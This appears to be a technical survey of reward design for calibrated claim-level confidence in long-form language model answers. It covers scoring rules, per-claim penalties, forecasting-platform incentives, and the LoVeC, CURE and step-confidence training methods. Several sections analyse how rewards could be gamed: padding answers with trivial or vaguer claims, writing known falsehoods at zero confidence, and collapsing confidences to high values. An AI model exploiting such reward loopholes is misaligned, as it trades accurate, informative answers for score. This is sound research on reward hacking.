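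Adding a constant to each claim's score can reverse this. Neyman points out that a proper rule stays proper if you multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. If every answer has the same number of scored items, the constant doesn't change which answer scores best. For example, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes $1 - (y-c)^2$ in its reward, where $y$ is the label and $c$ the confidence. Each output has one answer and one confidence, so the 1 is harmless. In a sum over claims, the same 1 would give every claim with an honest confidence an expected score of at least 0.75. A model could then always raise its expected score by adding more claims, whereas without the 1 it would do best with an empty answer.

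### A reward averaged over risk thresholds

One way to choose the constant is to consider how readers will use the confidence. Readers differ in how much risk of error they accept, and a cautious reader would prefer to see only the claims that are very likely to be true. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base a reward on this idea in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.

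Wu and colleagues start from a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold $t$ of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 0.75. Because this penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, Wu and colleagues rescale the scores to 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for abstaining and $-1$ for a wrong answer, which keeps the break-even point at $t$.

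The model then states a confidence $p$ without knowing the threshold. For every $t$ up to $p$ the system gives the answer, which earns $2z-1$. For every higher $t$ it abstains, which earns $2t-1$. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average reward is

$$\int_0^p (2z-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = p(2z-1) + (p-p^2) = 2pz - p^2 .$$

Since $z$ is either 0 or 1, this equals $z - (p-z)^2$, the RLCR reward from Damani and colleagues. Its expected value is $p^2$ when the stated confidence is honest. Leaving a claim out is the same as abstaining at every threshold, which gives an average score of 0, so every claim with any chance of being true is worth making. The three claims about the physicist contribute 0.9025, 0.81 and 0.36 in expectation.

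Wu and colleagues also tried putting a random threshold in each prompt, but the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. Averaging over thresholds removes the need to mention one during training and lets a designer emphasize some readers over others. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative, continuous weighting of the thresholds gives a reward that deliberate errors never increase, provided the integral is finite.

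The weights affect the choice of claims. For example, if the designer counts only readers with thresholds above 0.6 and weights them equally, the expected reward for an honest claim is, up to a constant factor, $(p-0.6)^2$ when $p$ is above 0.6 and zero when it is below. The three claims would contribute 0.1225, 0.09 and 0. This builds a cut-off into the reward, but every confidence below 0.6 gets the same score, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish a claim at 0.5 from one at 0.1.

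Tan and colleagues' condition against deliberate errors, which they call *best effort*, requires the curve $G$ to rise, so that an honest model's expected reward increases with its chance of being right. The slope of $G$ at a given confidence is the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer stated with that confidence. This difference is smallest at confidence 0, so we only need to check it there. Under the Brier loss alone, a right answer stated at confidence 0 scores $-1$ and a wrong one scores 0, a difference of $-1$. A one-point bonus for correctness raises the difference to zero, which is just enough. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is infinitely negative, so no finite bonus is enough.

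Best effort is desirable on a quiz, where it prevents deliberate errors, because all the candidate answers respond to the same question. In a biography, the candidates are claims about different things, and the one most likely to be true may be trivial, such as the claim that Visser was once alive. Best effort therefore ranks trivial claims first in long-form writing.

A model can also make a claim more likely to be true by making it vaguer, and the reward $2pz - p^2$ has no term for how informative a claim is. Liu and Wang show their model a worked example about the Haymarket Riot of 1886. It gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators in a clash with strikers the day before, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. Honest reports would earn 0.16 on average for "two" and about 0.90 for "several".

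### A cost for each claim

The usual way to stop a model from making every claim it can think of is to subtract a penalty for each claim. If the penalty is $\varepsilon$ and the score before it is $2pz - p^2$, a claim's expected contribution becomes $p^2 - \varepsilon$, so making the claim raises the expected score only if $p$ is above $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A penalty of 0.6 therefore sets the threshold at about 0.77, while a threshold of 0.6 requires a penalty of 0.36.

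In the last stage of their training, which targets factuality, Liu and Wang use a plainer reward,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.6.$$

They explain that without the cost, a model could raise its reward by producing many claims, including many wrong ones. An honest model expects a reward of $p - \varepsilon$ from each claim, so adding a claim raises its expected total exactly when $p$ is above $\varepsilon$. The prize claim, at 0.60, has an expected reward of zero. The threshold argument gives the same expected reward, up to a factor of 2, for a single reader whose threshold is $\varepsilon$, if abstaining earns nothing.

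The sum of $(z_i - \varepsilon)$ doesn't depend on the stated confidences, so a model that wrote 0.99 after every claim would get the same score. Liu and Wang train the confidences in a separate stage. At inference they apply a confidence threshold of 0.8, so the final answer leaves out some claims that would have raised the expected score in training. If the confidences are accurate, these would be the claims with confidences between 0.6 and 0.8.

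When $\varepsilon$ is 0, any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, while at 1 even a claim certain to be true leaves it unchanged, so a perfect optimizer would gain nothing by writing. Liu and Wang tested values across this range and report that setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 made the model conservative and reduced recall.

Verifier errors also change the threshold. A claim raises the expected score if $ap + b(1-p)$ is above $\varepsilon$, where $a$ and $b$ are, as in the previous section, the chances that the verifier accepts a true claim and a false one. With the film star's figures, $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.02$, setting $\varepsilon = 0.6$ puts the threshold for $p$ at about 0.604. With Visser's, $a = 0.60$ and $b = 0.02$, even a claim that is certainly true has only a 60% chance of the label 1, so it just breaks even, and any less certain claim lowers the expected score.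 Under this reward, a model would do best to say nothing about Visser, however likely its claims were to be true. These figures are illustrative, but the same effect arises whenever the evidence for true claims is patchy and $\varepsilon$ is high.

The constant from the Brier term causes trouble when a designer tries to train correctness and confidence together. As a comparison for their staged method, Liu and Wang tested the joint reward

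$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( z_i + 1 - (z_i - p_i)^2 - \varepsilon \right).$$

The expected contribution of an honest claim is $p + 1 - p(1-p) - \varepsilon = 1 + p^2 - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ stayed at 0.6, as in the main experiments, this ranges from 0.4 to 1.4, so every honest claim raises the expected score. Even a false claim with a confidence of 0 adds 0.4. Restoring the confidence threshold of 0.77 would require raising $\varepsilon$ to 1.6.

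GRPO compares answers with each other, which would cancel a bonus that was the same for every answer. This bonus grows with the number of claims, so GRPO doesn't remove it, and an answer with 30 claims starts 4 points ahead of an answer with 20. Liu and Wang penalize answers that fail checks of format, relevance, verifiability or faithfulness to the model's reasoning, but a wrong birthplace could pass those checks, since it is relevant and easy to verify. In training, though, they observed overconfidence rather than deliberate falsehoods, so the incentive to write false claims is so far a theoretical result.

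### The rules side by side

| Reward or loss | Expected contribution of an honest claim | A claim pays when | Prize, $p = 0.60$ | Known falsehood, $p = 0$ | Origin of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier loss | Averages in a loss of $p(1-p)$ | $p(1-p)$ is below the current mean | Raises a mean of 0.126 | Lowers the mean | Sempere and Lawsen, first theorem |
| Total Brier loss | Adds a loss of $p(1-p)$ | Never | Loss of 0.24 | 0 | Calculated here |
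| $2pz - p^2$ | $p^2$ | $p > 0$ | +0.36 | 0 | Calculated here |
| $2pz - p^2 - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ | $p^2 - \varepsilon$ | $p > \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, about 0.77 | −0.24 | −0.6 | Calculated here |
| $z - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ | $p - \varepsilon$ | $p > \varepsilon$ | 0 | −0.6 | Calculated here |
| $z + 1 - (z-p)^2 - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ | $1 + p^2 - \varepsilon$ | Always | +0.76 | +0.4 | Calculated here |

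The last four rows are sums over claims. Wu and colleagues derived $2pz - p^2$, and the last two formulas are by Liu and Wang. The verifier-error bars and all the physicist figures are also calculated here. All these conditions describe a model that knows its own probabilities and maximizes its expected reward. Training only approximates that, so the conditions show which way a reward pushes a model but can't predict how far it will move.

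Among these rewards, only the two with an effective deduction for each claim exclude both weak guesses and known falsehoods while still rewarding likely claims. Even under these two, a claim at 0.99 confidence always earns more than one at 0.80, whatever the claims are about. The deduction determines which claims are worth making but doesn't change their ranking.

### One label for the whole answer

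Some pipelines have no labels for single claims. Wu and colleagues train a model on mathematics problems where the only label is whether the final answer is right, but the model still attaches a confidence to each step of its solution. The pipeline either multiplies these confidences or takes the smallest, then scores the result with $2pz - p^2$, where $p$ is the combined confidence and $z$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

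Propriety then applies only to the combined number, which many different sets of confidences can produce. Wu and colleagues describe a wrong ten-step solution with a confidence of 80% on every step. The product is 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution, although each step looks fairly safe. If the pipeline takes the minimum instead, at least one step must have a confidence of 11% to give the same result, which pushes the model to identify the weakest step.

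The product would favour very short answers if it were applied to a biography, because adding a claim can never raise the probability that every claim is true. Suppose the label is 1 only if every claim is true, and the claims are independent. The probability that all three claims about the physicist are true is 0.513, which gives an expected reward of 0.26. Leaving out the claim about the prize raises the expected reward to 0.73, and giving only the year of birth raises it to 0.90. In mathematics, leaving out a step is less attractive, because the final answer may depend on it.

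### The same incentives on forecasting platforms

People who forecast for points have faced these incentives for years. Sempere and Lawsen examined platforms such as Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus, where volunteers state probabilities for public events and choose which questions to answer. They quote advice from Philip Tetlock's book on forecasting to focus on questions where hard work is likely to help. They object that people need answers to the hard questions too, and that skill at finding easy ones is not worth rewarding.

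Some platforms score forecasters relative to the crowd by subtracting the crowd's Brier loss from the forecaster's own, so lower scores are better. According to Sempere and Lawsen's third theorem, someone who wants a low mean relative score should skip any question that isn't expected to lower it. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. Stating 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025 (Sempere and Lawsen print half that figure), while good forecasters tend to beat it by more than 0.05 on average. Answering this question would therefore worsen a good forecaster's average, even though it would correct the crowd.

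Relative scoring does change which questions pay. If the crowd states $b$ and an honest forecaster states $q$, the forecaster's expected relative loss is

$$q(1-q) - \left[q(1-q) + (b-q)^2\right] = -(b-q)^2 .$$

The uncertainty of the event cancels, leaving only the disagreement with the crowd. One could score claims the same way against a baseline model. A claim to which both models assigned 0.99 would score zero, while the prize claim would score 0.16 if the baseline assigned it 0.20. The curve is still convex, as the general result requires, but its lowest point is now at the baseline's probability. Such a score would no longer reward platitudes, but it would reward obscure trivia for which the baseline's probability happened to be far off.

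Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip questions, but it also rewards forecasters for answering every question. By Sempere and Lawsen's fourth theorem, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should still copy the average community forecast. Suppose two others have stated 0.2 and 0.6. If the event happens, their average loss is 0.40, and a copied forecast of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the losses are 0.20 and 0.16. Either way, the copier's loss is 0.04 lower than their average.

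Metaculus had a similar incentive, since forecasters there generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. One of the two authors, who was among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast. Sempere and Lawsen don't consider this a disaster, because newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly may improve the crowd's forecast and get plenty of practice. But they think copied forecasts do harm by making the community's probability slow to respond to news.

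A combination rule can also make dishonesty pay, if the weight of a forecast depends on the outcome. Good Judgment Open multiplied a forecaster's average loss by the share of the question's lifetime in which the forecaster had taken part. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks are its whole lifetime. Otherwise it stays open for a year, and they are two weeks out of 52. A forecast for the first two weeks thus counts 26 times as much if the event happens. The best report for that period is

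$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}} \approx 0.74,$$

although the forecaster believes 0.10. Their repair is to weight each period by the question's planned length, whatever happens.

A claim pipeline has the same problem if it discards claims that the verifier can't settle and true claims are easier to settle than false ones. Suppose it keeps 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, the best confidence for the prize is then $0.54/(0.54+0.12)$, or about 0.82, instead of 0.60.

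To keep forecasters from picking easy questions, Sempere and Lawsen propose that platforms require a forecast on every question. A milder version assigns the community median to each question a forecaster skips and averages the Brier losses over all questions. Forecasters then can't avoid the loss on a hard question by skipping it, and they gain nothing by entering the median themselves. If the median is bad, those who leave it uncorrected share its loss. The drawback they mention is that the first people to forecast on a question get no reward for going first. Their other proposals, such as lotteries in which a better score earns more tickets, mostly deal with contests where only the top few win or where forecasters keep information to themselves.

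Both versions need a list of questions that the platform has written in advance, and a user who asks for a biography of Johanna Visser doesn't supply one.

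## Training models on claim-level confidence

Researchers have trained models to choose their own claims and state confidences without such a list. *LoVeC* uses a label for each sentence, Liu and Wang use one for each claim, and Wu and colleagues use only one, for the final answer.

### A score after every sentence

*LoVeC*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, has the model write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence and rewards scores that agree with the verifier's grade on the same scale. The aim is to flag false sentences, not to remove them, so a false sentence followed by a 0 counts as a success.

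The researchers evaluate the model in two settings. In *free-form tagging*, the model writes the answer and the scores together, as it would for a user. Each model writes a different text, so one that writes easier sentences may look better calibrated. In *iterative tagging*, the researchers avoid this problem by fixing a text in advance, and the model adds only the scores, one sentence at a time. At each sentence it sees the question, the earlier sentences and the scores it gave them.

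Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The scores in these examples are GPT-4o's grades, and this stage is mainly meant to teach the model the format. The researchers then train for one more pass through the data, using either more fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. The data come from WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 entities that people had asked chatbots about. The researchers keep a tenth of the set for testing.

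In the GRPO version, the reward for an answer is the mean logarithmic score of its sentences, after some rescaling. The frozen copy of the model described earlier provides the grades. GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. To build each pair, the researchers have GPT-4o grade the sentences in an answer from the untrained model. The preferred version includes these grades as scores, while the rejected version has the same sentences with random wrong scores. This method needs no verifier during training, but it isn't based on a proper scoring rule. Suppose four in five sentences of some kind deserve a 10 and the fifth deserves a 0. The calibrated score is 8, but preferred answers never give these sentences an 8, so in theory DPO makes the model less likely to do so.

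The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with all values multiplied by 100. ECE-M is a version of calibration error for graded labels. LUQ, the main baseline, samples further answers and measures how far they agree with each sentence.

| Method | ECE-M, WildHallucinations | Brier loss | Rank correlation | ECE-M, biographies | Brier loss | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ (sampling) | 21.5 | 14.5 | 56.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 63.8 |
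| Untrained model, prompted for scores | 6.0 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 20.9 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning only, iterative | 15.2 | 9.1 | 51.1 | 25.8 | 16.6 | 56.0 |
| GRPO, iterative | 2.5 | 5.7 | 57.0 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 64.7 |
| DPO, iterative | 5.0 | 6.0 | 60.4 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, free-form | 8.2 | 6.0 | 63.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 68.7 |
| DPO, free-form | 5.4 | 6.3 | 62.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 67.4 |

GRPO reduced ECE-M on WildHallucinations from 15.2 to 2.5, passing through 9.4, 5.9 and 4.2 at successive checkpoints, and reduced the Brier loss from 9.1 to 5.7. The improvement carried over to biographies, which were not in the training data. However, the starting ECE-M of 15.2 was measured on the fine-tuned model. The untrained model's ECE-M on WildHallucinations was only 6.0, although its scores hardly ranked the sentences. Most sentences in this set were probably true, so a model that gives every sentence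 a high score looks fairly well calibrated.

The advantage over LUQ is mostly in calibration. In iterative tagging, GRPO's rank correlation on WildHallucinations is 57.0, against 56.8 for LUQ. The comparison uses LUQ's raw agreement scores, and a developer with labels could reduce LUQ's ECE-M with little effort by rescaling them as described earlier. The two methods also detect different errors. Averaging LUQ's scores with those of the DPO model raised the rank correlation by about five points, though it sometimes made calibration slightly worse.

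Fine-tuning alone did much worse than the other two methods, even though its examples contained the verifier's grades. One likely reason is that the tests always take the model's most probable token. If sentences of some kind receive a 10 six times in ten and a 3 otherwise, a model that has learned this perfectly will write 10. The mean grade is 7.2, and a proper scoring rule would reward writing 7. Fine-tuning also treats 9 and 2 as equally wrong when the example has a 10. In one case study, the GRPO model's most probable grade was 10, followed by 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, while the fine-tuned model's second most probable grade after 10 was 0.

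### The published reward code

*LoVeC* prints the code of its reward, which contains two steps that the formula in the main text lacks. The code first divides the score and the grade by 10 and moves confidences of 0 and 1 inwards by one millionth, so that the logarithm stays finite. With $p$ for the confidence and $y$ for the grade, it computes

$$\ell = -\left[y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\right], \qquad r = 10\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{6.908}\right).$$

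The constant 6.908 is half the largest possible loss, so $r$ runs from −10 to 10. The code then raises the reward's magnitude to the power of 1.5 and keeps its sign, which widens the range to ±31.6. Finally, it adds a correctness bonus of 0.15 times the grade, up to 1.5 points. An invalid score gets a reward of −30.

Evaluating the code for a sentence that is simply true or false gives these rewards:

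| Score the model writes | Reward if true (grade 10) | Reward if false (grade 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.1 | −31.6 |
| 9 | 32.4 | 17.2 |
| 8 | 31.6 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 27.0 |
| 0 | −30.1 | 31.6 |

Nearly all of the penalty comes from giving a false sentence a 10 or a true sentence a 0. Writing 10 instead of 9 gains 0.7 points if the sentence is true and loses 48.8 if it is false, so it raises the expected reward only when the sentence is at least 98.5% likely to be true. A false sentence given a 9 still receives a reward of 17.2.

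The correctness bonus is too small to do much to discourage known falsehoods. A known falsehood followed by a stated confidence of 0 earns 31.6, which is more than the expected reward for any sentence with less than about a 95% chance of being true. The model could in principle exploit this weakness of the logarithmic score, which Tan and colleagues analysed, but according to the paper, the share of true content in the answers did not fall.

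The stretch also makes the rule slightly improper. Let $q$ be the probability that the sentence is true, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the values of $r$ when it turns out true and false. The model then maximizes $q\,r_1^{1.5} + (1-q)\,r_0^{1.5}$, where both values are positive unless $p$ is within about 0.001 of 0 or 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\sqrt{\frac{r_1}{r_0}} .$$

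The stretch introduces the square root, which moves the best report from $p = q$ to a value farther from 0.5. For $q = 0.80$ the best report is $p = 0.8197$, where $r_1 = 9.71$ and $r_0 = 7.52$, and for $q = 0.95$ it is about 0.963.

The error rarely matters because the model can write only whole numbers. At a true probability of 0.80, a score of 8 is still best. The point at which 9 becomes better than 8 moves from 0.855 to 0.834, so only sentences with a true probability between these values get a different score. Graded labels weaken the effect further, because stretching the reward changes which score earns the most only when the model can't predict a sentence's grade exactly, as with yes/no labels.

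The researchers also tried rewards based on the absolute and squared difference between score and grade, but the logarithmic version gave the best calibration. The absolute difference is weak because it is not a proper scoring rule with yes/no labels. A model maximizes its expected reward by giving a 10 to any claim that is more likely true than false.

### Separate stages for calibration and factuality

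Liu and Wang's method, CURE, trains a model's claims and its probabilities separately, in three stages. This is possible because the model lists its claims with probabilities before it writes the final text.

The first stage teaches the model to write usable lists of claims. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the main experiments, produces examples by imitating a few handwritten ones. VERISCORE checks the claims, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B corrects the confidences and the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuning on 2,987 such examples teaches the format, but the model still writes claims that are off-topic or impossible to check. Asked to continue the series "hydrogen, lithium, boron", it listed the claim that "the series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", with a confidence of 0.99. A reader who sees only this claim can't tell which series it refers to. A round of GRPO then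 rewards claims for being relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning, but not yet for being true.

In the calibration stage, the model writes four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and Liu and Wang select the answer with the worst Brier loss for each prompt. The 70B model then rewrites the confidences in that answer to fit the verifier's labels, without changing the claims. DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected version to the original. Since the claims are the same in both, the preference can only concern the confidences and the reasoning about them.

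The last stage uses GRPO to make the claims more accurate, with the per-claim reward of $z - \varepsilon$ from the previous section. Ordinarily GRPO makes every token of a successful answer more likely, including the digits of its confidences. If the model stated 0.99 throughout an answer with many true claims, it would learn to write 0.99 more often. Liu and Wang therefore mask the confidences and the reasoning about them, so only the claim tokens receive credit. The confidences can still change somewhat, because the same weights produce the claims and the numbers.

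| Llama 3.1 8B after | Accuracy, FactBench | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, LongFact | AUROC | Accuracy, biographies | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable lists | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 | 83.7% | 0.598 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Calibration | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 | 89.8% | 0.656 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Factuality | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 | 90.2% | 0.669 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

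Accuracy here is factual precision, and FactBench is a set of real user questions that tend to provoke errors. L2RF, an earlier method that rewards precision, detail and relevance but ignores confidence, reached 77.1% on FactBench, 79.4% on LongFact and 47.1% on biographies. CURE scored well above L2RF on all three, though it writes its own list of claims, while an extractor produces the claims for the baselines. CURE also worked on Qwen3 4B, where accuracy on FactBench rose from 53.2% to 80.4% and AUROC from 0.512 to 0.661.

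The largest gains in accuracy came from the calibration stage, which is surprising because the claims are the same within each of its training pairs. Liu and Wang take this as a sign that learning to estimate uncertainty helps a model write accurate claims. A simpler explanation is that the system deletes claims with a confidence below 0.8 before it writes the final text. If accuracy refers to the remaining claims, better confidences would raise it even if the model proposed the same claims as before.

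On FactBench, the calibration stage raised AUROC but left ECE unchanged and worsened the Brier loss from 0.200 to 0.214. This may be due to how the 70B model sets confidences in the corrected examples. For a type of claim that is true 60% of the time, it sets a high confidence when the claim is true and a low or middling one when it isn't. The model being trained learns which claims deserve more confidence than others, but 0.6 is rarely the target.

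The biographies are a partial exception to CURE's success. The untrained model, with confidences computed from its token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.124 and an AUROC of 0.691 on them, both better than CURE's. Liu and Wang attribute this to the untrained model's low accuracy (45.7%) combined with its uniformly low confidences. That could explain the ECE but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences.

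### Why joint training failed

Liu and Wang also tried to train correctness and confidence together, starting from the model with usable lists and applying GRPO with the joint reward from the previous section. These are the results on FactBench:

| Further training | Answers per prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint GRPO | 4 | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
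| Joint GRPO | 8 | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint GRPO | 16 | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint GRPO, weighted Brier term | 16 | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| GRPO for calibration only, weighted | 16 | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO for calibration only | 4 | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO for calibration, then GRPO for factuality | 4 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

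Joint training produced claims nearly as accurate as those from separate stages, but AUROC stayed near 0.62. About 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9, for true and false claims alike.

Liu and Wang blame skewed labels and answer-level rewards. As the model improves, true claims increasingly outnumber false ones, so it can keep the Brier loss low by stating high confidence in every claim. GRPO also gives one reward to a whole answer, although calibration concerns single claims. Two answers to the same prompt contain different claims, and the difference in reward mostly reflects which answer has more true ones.

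The table gives little support to the first explanation. Liu and Wang tested it by giving the rarer label more weight in the Brier term. AUROC only moved from 0.620 to 0.621, so correcting the skew did not restore the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The weights also change which stated confidence gets the best expected score. If a false claim counted four times as much as a true one, the best confidence to state for a claim with an 80% chance of being true would be 0.5. ECE improved slightly, from 0.154 to 0.143, perhaps because the weights pull down confidences that were too high.

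The second explanation is more plausible. As a rough calculation, suppose a model states 0.95 for each of 20 claims, and 84% of such claims are true. Its overconfidence lowers the joint reward by $(0.95-0.84)^2 = 0.012$ per claim, or about 0.24 for the answer. Turning one false claim into a true one raises the reward by 1.9, so one extra true claim that occurs by chance has about eight times the effect of the overconfidence across the whole answer.

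The two parts of the reward also become nearly identical as confidences approach 1. At $p = 1$, the calibration term $1-(z-p)^2$ equals 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the same as the correctness reward. Liu and Wang observed that the two rewards rose and fell together during training. This would follow from the formula once confidences had collapsed to near 1, so it doesn't show what caused the collapse.

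Sampling more answers per prompt should average out some of the noise, but AUROC rose only from 0.608 to 0.620 as the number of answers increased. Training with GRPO on the calibration term alone left AUROC at 0.602, slightly below its starting point, so competition with the correctness reward cannot be the full explanation. The result fits the second explanation, since the claims still varied between answers.

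DPO's success is harder to interpret because it had two advantages that the table doesn't separate. It compares answers with identical claims, which should help if the second explanation is right, and it gets confidences written by a much larger model that has seen the labels. Running GRPO on a fixed list of claims, with only the confidences varying, would have separated them. *LoVeC* also shows that GRPO can work with rewards for whole answers. There, GRPO raised the rank correlation in free-form tagging from 58.8 to 63.1, although the sampled answers contained different sentences. But the reward differed in being logarithmic, averaged over sentences instead of summed, and based on graded labels.

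How badly joint training failed also depends on the measure. With eight answers per prompt, its Brier loss was 0.181, better than the 0.195 of the separate stages. Liu and Wang give more weight to AUROC because a model can do well on the other two measures by always stating its average accuracy. A model that always stated 0.844 on claims that are 84.4% accurate would have a Brier loss of 0.132. If accuracy and Brier loss refer to the same claims, every model in the table had a higher Brier loss than that. The separate stages produced confidences that rank claims somewhat better but still need rescaling.

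### Step confidences from the final answer alone

Wu and colleagues train on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, so they don't have to check every claim. Their model, Qwen3 4B, reasons privately and then writes its solution in steps, each with a confidence and a short explanation of any doubt. One version of the pipeline multiplies the step confidences and the other takes the smallest, as described in the previous section.

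They then tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 extremely difficult competition problems. GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. They used these judgements only for evaluation, so the model was never trained on labels for individual steps.

Their main measure imagines a user who hides every step below some threshold. It compares the ratio of correct to incorrect steps that remain, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when nothing is hidden, and takes the logarithm. The definition looks complicated, but it simplifies. A step with confidence $p$ stays visible for every threshold up to $p$, so averaging over thresholds simply weights each step by its confidence. The measure then becomes

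$$\ln \frac{\text{mean confidence in correct steps}}{\text{mean confidence in incorrect steps}} .$$

| Model | Gain on this measure | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier loss | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 0.027 | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.019 | 0.719 | 0.130 | 0.104 | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 0.068 | 0.601 | 0.210 | 0.211 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, product | 0.183 | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.305 | 49.7% |
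| Qwen3 4B, minimum | 0.301 | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.251 | 53.7% |

The product version scores 0.183, the minimum version 0.301, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.019. If the logarithm is natural, confidence is on average 20%, 35% and 2% higher, respectively, in correct steps than in incorrect ones. The minimum version's higher score fits the incentive, described earlier, to pick out the weakest step. The product version did better on whole solutions, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.863.

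The comparison with Gemini looks less dramatic on other measures. A ratio of means favours models that state low confidences. Stating 0.2 for correct steps and 0.1 for incorrect ones would score 0.69, while stating 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.12. On AUROC, which ignores the overall level of confidence, the product version leads Gemini by 0.741 to 0.719. Gemini is far better on calibration error and Brier loss. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its higher accuracy, and the numbers mostly support that explanation. A constant confidence equal to Gemini's accuracy would have a Brier loss of 0.097, slightly better than Gemini's actual 0.104. The trained models don't beat this kind of baseline either. A constant equal to each model's own accuracy would score about 0.25, which the minimum version matches, while the product version does worse.

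Labels for the final answer also don't show which step went wrong. Suppose a ten-step solution fails because of an error in step 3. If the reward depends on the minimum of the step confidences, the model earns the same reward for a low confidence in step 3 as for the same low confidence in step 8. A correct answer doesn't prove that every step was right either, because two errors can cancel out or a wrong remark may not affect the answer.

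The AUROC values compare steps across all 100 problems, so they don't establish how well the model locates errors within a solution. A model could score well by lowering its confidence in every step of its solutions to hard problems. Wu and colleagues note that incorrect solutions often contain several errors. GPT-5 also had information on whether each final answer was right when it judged the steps, which may have biased it toward finding errors in failed solutions. Comparing only steps within the same solution would be a clearer test.

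They tried another source of step confidences and found the same problem. PPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, trains a second network to predict, at every token, whether the solution will succeed. This network's prediction fell when the solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that caused it. The network had learned to predict the outcome, as it was trained to do, rather than to check the current step.

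This approach is poorly suited to biographies because they have no final answer. Whether Johanna Visser was born in 1891 doesn't affect whether she won a medal, so a label for one claim gives almost no information about the other.

### Confidences that cluster at high values

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why reinforcement learning may fail to spread confidences out. The researchers sampled ten answers per mathematics question, each with a confidence, from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. All three models almost always gave one of a few high values. Fewer than 5% of the confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers received the same high values as right ones.

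When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the number of different confidences per question stayed low. The model shifted between a few values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On a harder set of problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

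The reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes the confidence $c_i$, let $u_i$ be the expected reward for writing it, and let $J$ be the average reward. The update for $c_i$ is then proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of samples and 0.3 in the rest. With the Brier loss as the penalty, the expected reward is −0.57 for 0.9 and −0.21 for 0.3. Although 0.3 is better, its update is only $0.01 \times 0.356$, or about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the update would be 0.09, about 25 times as large. When the model states 0.3 only 1% of the time, there is also an 85% chance that it doesn't occur in a group of 16 samples.

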